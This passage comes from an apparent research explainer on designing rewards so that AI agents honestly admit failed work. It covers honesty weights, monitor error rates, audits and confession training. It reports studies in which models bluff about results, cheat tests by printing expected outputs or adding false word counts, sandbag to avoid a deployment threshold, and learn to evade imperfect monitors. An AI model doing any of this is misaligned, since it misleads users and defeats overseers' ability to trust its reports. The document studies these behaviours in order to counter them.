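A model could stop giving the honest verdict because it can no longer tell the cases apart, or because the other verdict earns more reward. Bottman and Oblomkov distinguished these explanations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it was 99% accurate on two-level puzzles, and then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

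Given a random pair of puzzles, one whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the probe ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But its scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the goals that didn't follow as following, which is also how the models now answered. In the runs that stayed honest or recovered, the probe was still at least 91% accurate with that cutoff.

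The collapsed models therefore kept the distinction but changed what they reported, which supports calling the behaviour bluffing. The evidence is more limited for other tasks. On three-level puzzles, the probe was only about 90% accurate to begin with, and the paper does not report probes for code. A probe can also find information that the model does not use when it answers.

### Penalties for cheating in the work

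A second set of experiments directly tested the size of a penalty, but for cheating on the task rather than for false reports. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems for 120 steps. A solution earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a monitor's score, from 0 to 1, for how much it looked like a shortcut, such as printing the expected outputs. The prompt explicitly allowed this shortcut, so the high rates of cheating do not indicate how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

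Some runs included problems with wrong visible tests, which no honest solution could pass. The table gives results on separate problems with correct tests.

| Penalty λ | Training problems | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct tests only | 85.1% | 8.3 |
| 0 | Some with wrong tests | 81.6% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | Some with wrong tests | 81.3% | 9.5 |
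| 1 | Some with wrong tests | 29.8% | 23.1 |
| 2 | Correct tests only | 2.4% | 28.7 |
| 10 | Some with wrong tests | 2.7% | 27.4 |
| 10 | Correct tests only | 4.7% | 28.7 |

Across all settings tested, penalties of 2 or 10 with this monitor cut the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%. The honest passes are less impressive than they look, because only 16 or 17 per 100 attempts also passed hidden tests, up from 3–6 without a penalty.

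The break-even calculation fits these results fairly well. At λ = 0.5, a cheating solution that passed still got a reward of about 0.56, while a failed solution got about −0.08. At λ = 1, the rewards were about 0.11 and −0.05. Using the scores from λ = 1, cheating stops getting a higher reward than an honest failure at a λ of about 1.2, which is between the penalty that worked partially and the one that worked well. On problems that the model can solve honestly, an honest pass gets a higher reward than a cheating one at any of these penalties. This may be why cheating at λ = 1 eventually fell to zero on the held-out problems, between steps 260 and 360 in six longer runs. At λ = 0.5, it rose to 95% between steps 140 and 240.

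Rewards do not fully explain the share of solutions that cheat. With a different monitor at λ = 0.5, cheating solutions kept a higher reward, 0.66, but their share fell to 53%. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why.

A large penalty could also stop the model from submitting anything. At λ = 10, the other monitor's small scores on honest solutions added up to an average penalty of 2 points, twice the reward for passing. The share of attempts with no solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, and honest passes fell to 2 per 100 attempts. The same type of monitor, refitted with better labels, did not have this effect. A large penalty on flagged reports carries the same risk.

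In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also studied cheating in programming tasks. They calculated from each starting model whether GRPO's first updates would favour or discourage cheating. In 33 of 39 runs, the direction of this effect correctly predicted whether training would suppress the cheating. The size of the effect did not show which reward design would work best.

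## How can the honesty weight be set and checked before training?

A developer can estimate the break-even weight, G/(d − f), before training starts, because the judge and the checker already exist. The estimate requires different reports of the same work, like the matched reports that Yang and colleagues proposed. They note that nobody has yet tested whether training with such feedback makes reports more faithful without slowing the work.

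### The matched-report test

1. Collect transcripts of failed tasks, sorted by type, and confirm each failure with evidence that neither grader sees, such as hidden tests.
2. Write three reports for each transcript. For a failed repair, the overstated report might say "The bug is fixed and all tests pass", the faithful one "I changed the parser, but two of the nine tests still fail", and the over-hedged one "I made some changes, but I can't say whether any of them help".
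3. Score every report with the judge and the checker, using the same prompts as in training.
4. For each task type, calculate G as the average task score of the overstated reports minus that of the faithful ones. The catch rate d is the share of overstated reports that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate f is the share of faithful ones.
5. Calculate the break-even weight for each type and add a margin for sampling error.

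Each set of reports describes the same work, so differences in the quality of the work cancel out, unlike in Advani's comparison of confident and candid runs.

The over-hedged reports show whether the combined score rewards vagueness. If the judge scores them above the faithful reports and the checker flags both equally often, no honesty weight will make the faithful reports score higher, so the developer has to change the checker's instructions.

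Suppose the test gives these results for three equally common task types, with a false alarm rate of 10% for each:

| Task type | G | d | Break-even weight | Admission's lead at w = 0.8 | Weight with margin, 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes with tests | 0.20 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Deployments | 0.30 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Research summaries | 0.40 | 40% | 1.33 | −0.16 | 2.20 |
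| All types together | 0.30 | 67% | 0.53 | 0.15 | – |

A weight of 0.8 looks safe on average, but a false claim about a failed research summary still earns 0.16 more than an admission.

The last column allows for sampling error. Dividing G by d − f gives unstable results when d and f are close, so it is safer to calculate the admission's lead for each transcript:

$$w\,(H_{\text{faithful}} - H_{\text{overstated}}) - (T_{\text{overstated}} - T_{\text{faithful}})$$

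The developer then picks a weight that makes the average lead at least twice its standard error. The figures in the table hold if the gap in task scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the checker's errors on the two reports are independent. With 400 research transcripts instead of 100, the weight needed falls from 2.20 to 1.67.

A weight can also be too high when the agent is unsure whether it succeeded. To find the upper limit, the developer repeats the test on tasks that succeeded and measures S, the amount that working results add to the task score when the agent reports failure. If S is 0.6 for research summaries, the limit is 0.6/0.3, or 2.0. The weight based on 100 transcripts is above this limit, and the weight based on 400 is below it.

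Each task type can have its own weight, since GRPO compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt. GRPO also rescales rewards, so the developer should check the weight by applying GRPO's credit formula to groups of reports sampled from the starting model. On failed tasks, reports that admit the failure should get more credit on average than reports that falsely claim success.

### Telling a false claim from an honest mistake

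The developer knows which of the written reports are false. The agent's own reports are harder to label, because an agent can report success after every available test has passed and still be wrong.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, studied a similar problem with cheating. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete. Three scripted runs with six orders each all had a visible score of 1.0, although only half of the orders were correct:

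- In an honest failure, the agent recorded all six orders from real evidence but got two quantities wrong and left some evidence out of another entry.
- In one form of cheating, it processed three orders and marked all six complete.
- In another, it processed three orders and removed the rest from the list.

Kezendirane distinguished the honest failure from the other cases by replaying the actions, undoing any suspicious step and recalculating the score. Clearing the unsupported marks or restoring the missing orders cut the score to 0.5. The honest failure's score stayed at 1.0 because it had no suspicious step to undo.

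A developer can label each report using only the transcript up to the moment the agent made it. If that record contradicts the claim or doesn't establish it, the claim is false. If the record supported the claim and only a later test overturned it, the agent made an honest mistake. To measure how much a false claim added to the task score, the developer can replace the report with one that matches the record and score the task again.

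These labels describe behaviour and cannot separate deliberate gaming from confusion, as Kezendirane says of the replay labels. They are still enough for setting a weight, because the reward depends on the graders' scores, not the agent's intentions.

The same experiment shows why developers should measure false alarms on honest failures. The table treats each monitor's results as a catch rate and a false alarm rate, and gives the break-even weight for a claim gain of 0.3. The weights are illustrative because the monitors were checking for cheating rather than false reports, and only 14 runs in the sample involved cheating.

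| Monitor | Cheating runs caught | Honest failures flagged | d − f | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-question prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checklist prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two-question prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The checklist prompt more than tripled the small model's catch rate but lowered the break-even weight only slightly, because the model also flagged more than half of the honest failures.

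A good catch rate on familiar cheating may not carry over to new kinds. In a follow-up, scripted agents raised the completed share by adding orders from outside the task. Gemini and the two rules flagged none of the 25 runs, although Gemini's explanations usually mentioned the extra orders. The small model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

### Raising the weight or auditing more

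In the example above, the developer could make admissions the higher-scoring choice on research summaries by raising the weight from 0.8 to above 1.33. Alternatively, the developer could raise the catch rate with random audits, in which a person or a stronger tool checks the claim thoroughly.

Suppose audits cover a third of all claims of success and catch every false one they cover. The checker misses 60% of false claims, and the audits catch a third of those, so the catch rate rises from 40% to 60% and the break-even weight falls to 0.80. If the audit also corrects the task score, an audited false claim also loses its advantage on T. The claim gain then falls from 0.40 to 0.27, and the break-even weight falls further, to 0.53.

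Raising the weight adds no running costs, but it increases the penalty for every false alarm, and it cannot help where the checker flags false claims no more often than honest reports. Audits can help there if they use different evidence from the checker. If the checker missed every false claim about research summaries, auditing a third of them and correcting their task scores would give a break-even weight of about 1.14, whereas no weight would break even without the audits.

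Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, tested whether audits and fines teach agents to report. A team earns a shared reward for completed tasks, some of which are unsafe, and any agent that witnesses a task can stop it by reporting. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. Silence therefore costs an agent

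$$\text{base cost} + \text{fine} \times \text{audit probability}$$

on average, and doubling the fine adds as much as doubling the audits.

Let B be the total reward for the unsafe tasks and D the total expected cost of silence. If D is greater than B, the team earns more when everyone reports than when everyone stays silent. But training may not get there. If each task has k witnesses that share one policy, stay silent with probability p and act independently, the expected reward is

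$$Bp^k - Dp$$

With B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4, universal silence earns −0.5 and universal reporting earns 0. Near universal silence, however, one agent's report gives up the reward for all its tasks, while the others are still penalized for their silence. The slope is kB − D = 2.5 at p = 1 and stays positive down to about p = 0.72, so training pushes the team back towards silence above that point. Silence stops being a trap only when D exceeds kB, which is 4 here. With a single witness, this condition becomes D > B, the ordinary break-even for an agent reporting alone on its own work. The trap could matter when several copies of a model share responsibility for one project.

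In the experiments, agents that had already learned to stay silent continued training with audits. When a single network controlled all the agents and they acted independently, none of 48 runs produced agents that reported unsafe tasks while still completing safe ones. All 48 runs did when the agents acted on one shared random draw. With eight times the audit budget, 35 of the 48 runs with independently acting agents succeeded.

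The choice of whom to audit also mattered. In a separate experiment with several networks per team, Casheekar and Tangirala compared ways of allocating the same audit budget. One method targeted audits so that one group could learn to report first, then the next. With this method, the share of unsafe tasks completed was 57.4%, compared with 99.6% for a method that ignored the order of learning. But only 22 of 192 runs with the better targeting fully recovered.

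One obstacle was that the silent agents almost never reported, so most training batches contained no report of an unsafe task. A single agent can have the same problem. If it admits failure in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain an admission, so even an adequate honesty weight has little effect. Before training, the developer should check how often the starting model admits failure and, if it hardly ever does, first train it on examples of admissions.

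### Fitting the weight to example responses

OpenAI chose weights automatically in safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade responses on simple criteria, such as whether a refusal contained an apology. They added a weighted sum of these grades to an existing helpfulness reward. To fit the weights, they generated four responses to each prompt and specified how they should rank. For a request the model should refuse, a good refusal ranked above two flawed ones, and a response with the forbidden content came last. The fit penalises every pair in which the better response does not score at least one point higher than the worse one.

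Before training, the team checked how often the fitted reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one on held-out examples. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. In human evaluations, the trained model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases and needless refusals in 84.7%.

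For honesty, the examples can be matched reports, with the faithful report ranked first. But the weight that best fits this order can still be too low. In the running example, with task scores fixed at 0.5 for the false claim and 0.2 for the admission, this method chooses w = 1.3 whether the checker catches 70% of false claims or 30%. This weight equals the one-point margin plus the 0.3 gain from the false claim, and a higher one would only increase the penalty on pairs that the checker gets backwards. At a 30% catch rate, the break-even weight is 1.5, so with w = 1.3 the false claim still earns more on average than the admission (1.41 against 1.37). The developer therefore has to compare average rewards as well as rankings.

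If the checker usually ranks the pairs backwards, the fitted weight is negative, which is a useful warning. That warning is lost if the same checker helps select the examples. Mu and colleagues used their grader, among other filters, to confirm that generated responses had the intended traits, so any flaw it consistently missed could have affected both the fit and the held-out check. Grader accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest, and models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

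Fitting weights to ordinary preferences can also reward behaviour the developer doesn't want. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and fitted weights for 89 of them to rankings made by language models. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated opinions, which the team found by inspecting the weights and corrected by hand. A fitted honesty weight could likewise come out too low, or even negative, if raters prefer confident reports. A developer can see this more easily in a weighted sum than in an ordinary reward model.

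### Letting the weight rise until honesty meets a target

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that changes during training. The developer sets the largest acceptable share of dishonest reports, δ, and compares it with the measured share, x. After each step the weight becomes

$$w + \eta(x - \delta)$$

kept between zero and a cap. The step size η controls how fast it moves.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used this method for models that answer questions about images. The penalty was larger for errors that people find hard to spot. The table shows accuracy on questions involving such errors.

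| Model | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.5 | Fixed weight 1 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.5% | 47.1% | 50.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.9% | 60.7% | 59.6% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 56.8% | 57.0% | 63.8% | 65.1% |

The adaptive weight did best on these questions, although the better fixed weight gave slightly higher overall accuracy on both Qwen models. Two details also apply to honesty. The training algorithm discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and measuring errors only on the remaining groups lowered accuracy on these questions by 2 to 9 percentage points. The method also omits division by the standard deviation, which would have cancelled the weight.

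However, the Lagrangian method collapsed in all four of Li and colleagues' maths settings. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training models to find harmful prompts, reports that a poorly chosen step size makes the multiplier swing widely and destabilises training. An honesty weight is prone to such swings because false claims increase the reward again as soon as the weight drops below break-even. A multiplier normally falls once the model meets its target, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) observed in training. The developer can keep the weight from falling below break-even by using the value from the matched-report test as a floor. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above its limit.

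None of these changes corrects a faulty checker. Suppose 20% of tasks fail, the agent claims success every time, and the checker catches 30% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest reports. It then flags 14% of all reports. If the target is 15%, the multiplier falls to zero even though the agent never admits failure. If the target is 5%, a perfectly honest agent would still be flagged 10% of the time, and the multiplier would climb to its cap. *LACONIC* (2026), which uses a multiplier to limit response length, proves that its method converges only if the model can reach the target with the multiplier at or below its cap.

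A developer who knows d and f can estimate the true share of false claims as

$$\frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{d - f}$$

which gives 0.04/0.20, or the correct 20%, in this example. But if the agent learns to write false claims that the checker catches only 10% of the time, the flagged share falls to 10%, the same as for an honest agent. With the old value of d, the formula would report no false claims at all. It is safer to base the multiplier on failures that independent tests have confirmed.

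### What to watch during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends reporting reward and cost separately and plotting any multiplier over time. For honesty, the following measures would reveal most of the problems described so far:

| Measure | Source | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per 100 confirmed failures | Hidden tests or human checks | A lasting rise suggests that the weight is below break-even |
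| Failure reports per 100 confirmed successes | The same checks | A rise suggests that admissions earn too much |
| Task success | Held-out tasks with reliable tests | A fall suggests that the agent is giving up or avoiding hard work |
| Catch rate and false alarm rate | New matched reports and the agent's own reports | A smaller gap raises the break-even weight |
| Vague or missing reports | A sample that people read | A rise suggests that the agent avoids both claims and admissions |

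Some of the independent checks must never affect the reward, or the agent could learn to satisfy them too. The developer should break the results down by task type, for the same reason as before training. An early rise in false claims may reverse by itself, as it did in *Honesty Is a Race*, so the trend matters more than a single measurement.

The catch rate becomes harder to measure as training makes false claims rarer. An estimate of 70% based on 200 false claims has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But if the agent makes false claims on only 2% of its failures, collecting 200 false claims takes about 10,000 confirmed failures. Writing new matched reports from the current model's failed transcripts gives a quicker estimate.

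That estimate may be too high, because an agent can learn forms of lying that nobody thought to write. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it, and Kezendirane cites evidence that monitors trained on prompted cheating often miss cheating that develops during training. The developer also needs to test the checker on the false claims that the independent checks find. If the checker misses most of them, pausing training to improve it is better than raising the weight.

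## Would it be better to keep the two rewards separate?

Under a weighted sum, an honesty gate or strict priority, one training signal covers both the work and the report, so the reward for admitting failure has to offset any resulting loss in task score. A developer can avoid this by asking the model for a second output and rewarding it separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such a method, which the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

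After the model answers the user, it receives a system message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never changes the reward for the answer. If the model passes a test by cheating and then admits to it, it keeps the reward for passing and earns another for the admission.

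### Why an admission costs nothing

Suppose the system in the running example asks for a confession after each report on the failed repair. The confession judge has the same error rates as the honesty checker, accepting 30% of false confessions and 90% of honest ones.

| Report to the user | Confession | Reward for the answer | Reward for the confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success claim | Admits the failure | 0.5 | 0.9 |
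| False success claim | Denies the failure | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Candid admission | Admits the failure | 0.2 | 0.9 |

By the time the agent confesses, nothing it writes can change the first reward. An honest confession earns 0.6 more than a false one regardless of the claim gain, so there is no break-even weight to calculate. Honesty earns a higher reward as long as the judge flags false confessions more often than honest ones.

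When the two scores are combined, a large honesty weight can give the model an incentive to choose cautious repairs or fail on purpose. Separate rewards also remove this incentive, as long as the confession's reward reinforces only the confession. To ensure this, the developer must calculate a separate advantage for each output and apply it only to that output's tokens.

However, both outputs come from the same weights, so training one can still change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. OpenAI's researchers see an advantage in sharing weights, because the confessing model may have better access to its own earlier reasoning.

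### Can the model fool the confession judge?

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can earn more reward than lying even with a poor judge. They imagine a programming problem on which a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. Cheating earns more on the task, but the model then chooses whether to admit it in a confession. Even if a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

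They expect honest confessions to meet that standard easily. A model that cheated on purpose can show how it cheated, so the judge only has to verify that point instead of searching the whole answer for faults. The argument is weaker for honest mistakes, because a model that hasn't detected its failure has no evidence to offer. Consistent with this, Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally.

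As with the honesty weight, the comparison has to hold for each kind of misbehaviour the model can recognise, not just on average. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues gave a case where it fails. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the expected penalty for confessing is 50 times that for staying silent. The model could list a few trivial faults instead and get full marks.

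The commenter suggested a bonus that grows with the severity of the worst fault the model accurately confesses. For tampering that the judge would understand only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the reward lost when a confession is misunderstood. The authors replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the model, and a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. They also argued that a model that can't predict the judge perfectly is safer confessing.

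Other commenters doubted that this would hold for more capable models. A model could learn to confess whatever a human reader would conclude from the visible evidence. Such a model would be the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe. For faults that humans can't see, a false confession would then be as hard to detect as the fault itself. One reply proposed that developers plant subtle opportunities to cheat and reward models for reporting them. This would work only if models were equally honest about cheating when nobody had planted the opportunity.

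### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by adding false word counts such as "(12)" to its sentences. As training went on, the judge missed more of the answers that broke the rules.

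The confessions improved over the same period, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. In its confession about the chef's letter, it said it had labelled the sentences but had not met the required lengths.

This is direct evidence that a judge too weak to grade the work can still be good enough to train honest confessions. But a wrong word count is easy to check once someone points it out, unlike a weak argument in a research summary. OpenAI also didn't repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so some of the improvement could have come from the rest of the training.

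An independent replication with Qwen3-8B also found that confessions became more honest while the false labels persisted. It is a weaker test of the argument, because a word-counting program scored the confessions and the prompt included a request for the labels. Making the model number every word before confessing removed most of the false confessions, which suggests that the model had often confessed without checking. The model stayed honest when pressured in the prompt to look successful, but when instructed always to report full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

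### How much does confession training add?

In OpenAI's evaluations, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just the bad ones. If the model misbehaved in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have left 22% of that misbehaviour unconfessed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run, using evaluations unlike the training tasks. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of those confessions were already accurate. When it had behaved badly, the model was more likely after training to name the objective it had failed and attribute the failure to its bad behaviour. Before training, it had more often expressed uncertainty.

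The exception was an evaluation for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the prompt says that a model scoring above 50% will not be deployed. After training, fewer confessions fully acknowledged the sandbagging. Barak and colleagues read the missed cases and found that the model usually admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

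A commenter considered this more worrying than the authors did, because training had made the model less open about its motive. Confession training might work well for ordinary cheating but still hide other problems, and developers could overlook this because it wouldn't hurt performance. The authors agreed that confessions are better at revealing what a model did than why. They said that finding the reason generally takes an experiment, such as removing the threat from the prompt and rerunning the task, and that confessions needed more study before being deployed. The missing motive matters less in an agent's report on a failed repair, since the user mainly needs to know that the repair failed.

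It isn't clear whether the training made the model more honest or just more thorough. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in the untrained model's confessions and found none. Other models also confess without special training. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), researchers pressured models into lying, then removed the pressure and asked whether they had lied. The models' answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

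*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) started with models that lied when questioned about a hidden objective. Fine-tuning them to admit factual falsehoods raised the detection score from 0 to 0.98 out of 1, so training can correct real dishonesty in a follow-up answer. However, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the same fine-tuning causes more factual mistakes. Half of its training conversations open with a lie. Confession training doesn't require this, so it may not have the same side effect.

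### The user may still read a false report

In the table of rewards for the failed repair, an agent gets the highest total by claiming success to the user and then admitting the failure in its confession. Claiming success still earns 0.3 more than a candid report, just as it would with no honesty reward. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it" and found that models would confess to things they had hidden in the main answer.

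The agent also keeps its reward for the bad work, so training continues to reinforce that work. The developer can't simply take the reward away when the agent confesses. Training would then favour answers that make a denial more likely, because those answers would be more likely to keep their reward. One of OpenAI's researchers expects that a model with a strong habit of confessing might try something similar, by adding text to its own context to make the later confession inaccurate.

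A safer use is to treat confessions as bug reports. If many describe the same trick, the developer can fix the test or the judge's instructions before the next training run. After deployment, a system could show the confession to the user or send the task to a person for review.

Confession training might also make the main report more honest, but there is little evidence either way. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to be honest in a marked block while leaving its other answers alone. None of their versions worked better than training the model to be honest in its ordinary answers and then asking for the marked block. The block often contained the same lies as the answers.

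Adding an honest-looking section to a report isn't enough by itself. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol 100 synthetic agent logs in which a database query had never returned, and a question that only this query could answer. The model had to write an answer and append a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

The answer mentioned the missing data in all 30 cases where the record did, and neither mentioned it in 70 cases. Seventy records stated that nothing remained open. Without a record, adding "Be honest in your response." to the prompt cut the share of answers that omitted the problem from 73% to 9%. Most answers given with that instruction still used the outdated data, but with a caveat.

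Rocchia's experiment shows that a developer shouldn't treat a model's statement that nothing is unresolved as evidence unless the log confirms it. The experiment doesn't test confessions, because the model wrote the record in the same output as the answer and wasn't trained or separately rewarded for writing it.

### Paying an agent to report a flawed task

A related proposal would reward agents for reporting a task that can be gamed, before they game it. During training, the agent could use a tool to report that a test is faulty and explain how to exploit it. If judges accept the report, the agent earns slightly more than it would for passing, perhaps 1.1 instead of 1. Its author calls the idea plausible but untested.

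To show that an exploit works, the agent would submit two short solutions that differ by only a few lines and both obviously deserve to fail. The one containing the exploit would pass anyway, and the other would fail. Several judge models would check each report, and a person would confirm any they accepted.

If an exploit always works, reporting it earns more reward than using it only when the judges accept at least 91% of valid reports. If the exploit works half the time, 46% is enough. Unlike a confession, a report can replace the cheating, so training doesn't have to reward the agent for bad work first. But this makes honesty and task success compete for one reward again, as rewarding admissions does in a gated reward.

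The proposal includes several penalties to prevent over-reporting:

- After a rejected report, the agent has to attempt the same task without the option to report it. Judges then look for the exploit it described, and using it brings a severe penalty.
- An agent that makes too many false reports pays a penalty or loses the option to report for a while.
- Some tasks are ones the developer is confident are secure, so reporting them raises suspicion.
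- Others have a known flaw, and an agent that passes by exploiting it without reporting it is severely penalised.

The penalty for repeated false reports is essential because an agent that loses nothing when the judges reject a report can make a false one on every task and then do the work as usual. If the judges wrongly accepted 5% of these false reports, the agent would gain up to 0.055 per task. The author also warns that rewarding agents for finding exploits could make them better at cheating.

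### When can the rewards be separate?

A separate confession is practical when the developer controls the software around the agent, can ask for another output after the run, and has a person or system to read it. Many coding agents meet these conditions, since the confession could go to a monitoring system while the user gets the usual summary. A confession helps much less when the user sees only one message, or when another agent acts on that message before anyone checks the confession.

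Even with a single report, a developer could try using the task score to reinforce only the agent's actions and the honesty score to reinforce only its closing report. A claim of success could still raise the judge's grade, but the higher grade would no longer reinforce the claim. Any honesty weight above zero would then favour an admission, provided the checker is more likely to flag a false claim than an honest one. Hiding the report from the task judge would also keep the claim from distorting the grade for the work. None of the experiments with confessions tested this arrangement.

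The two rewards can't be kept separate when the agent's report is itself the work. A user who asks for a research summary judges the same sentences for usefulness and for accuracy, including any admission that the agent couldn't find an answer. Preference labels on complete responses can't be split into honesty and task-success scores either. In those cases the developer still needs a rule for combining the two scores.
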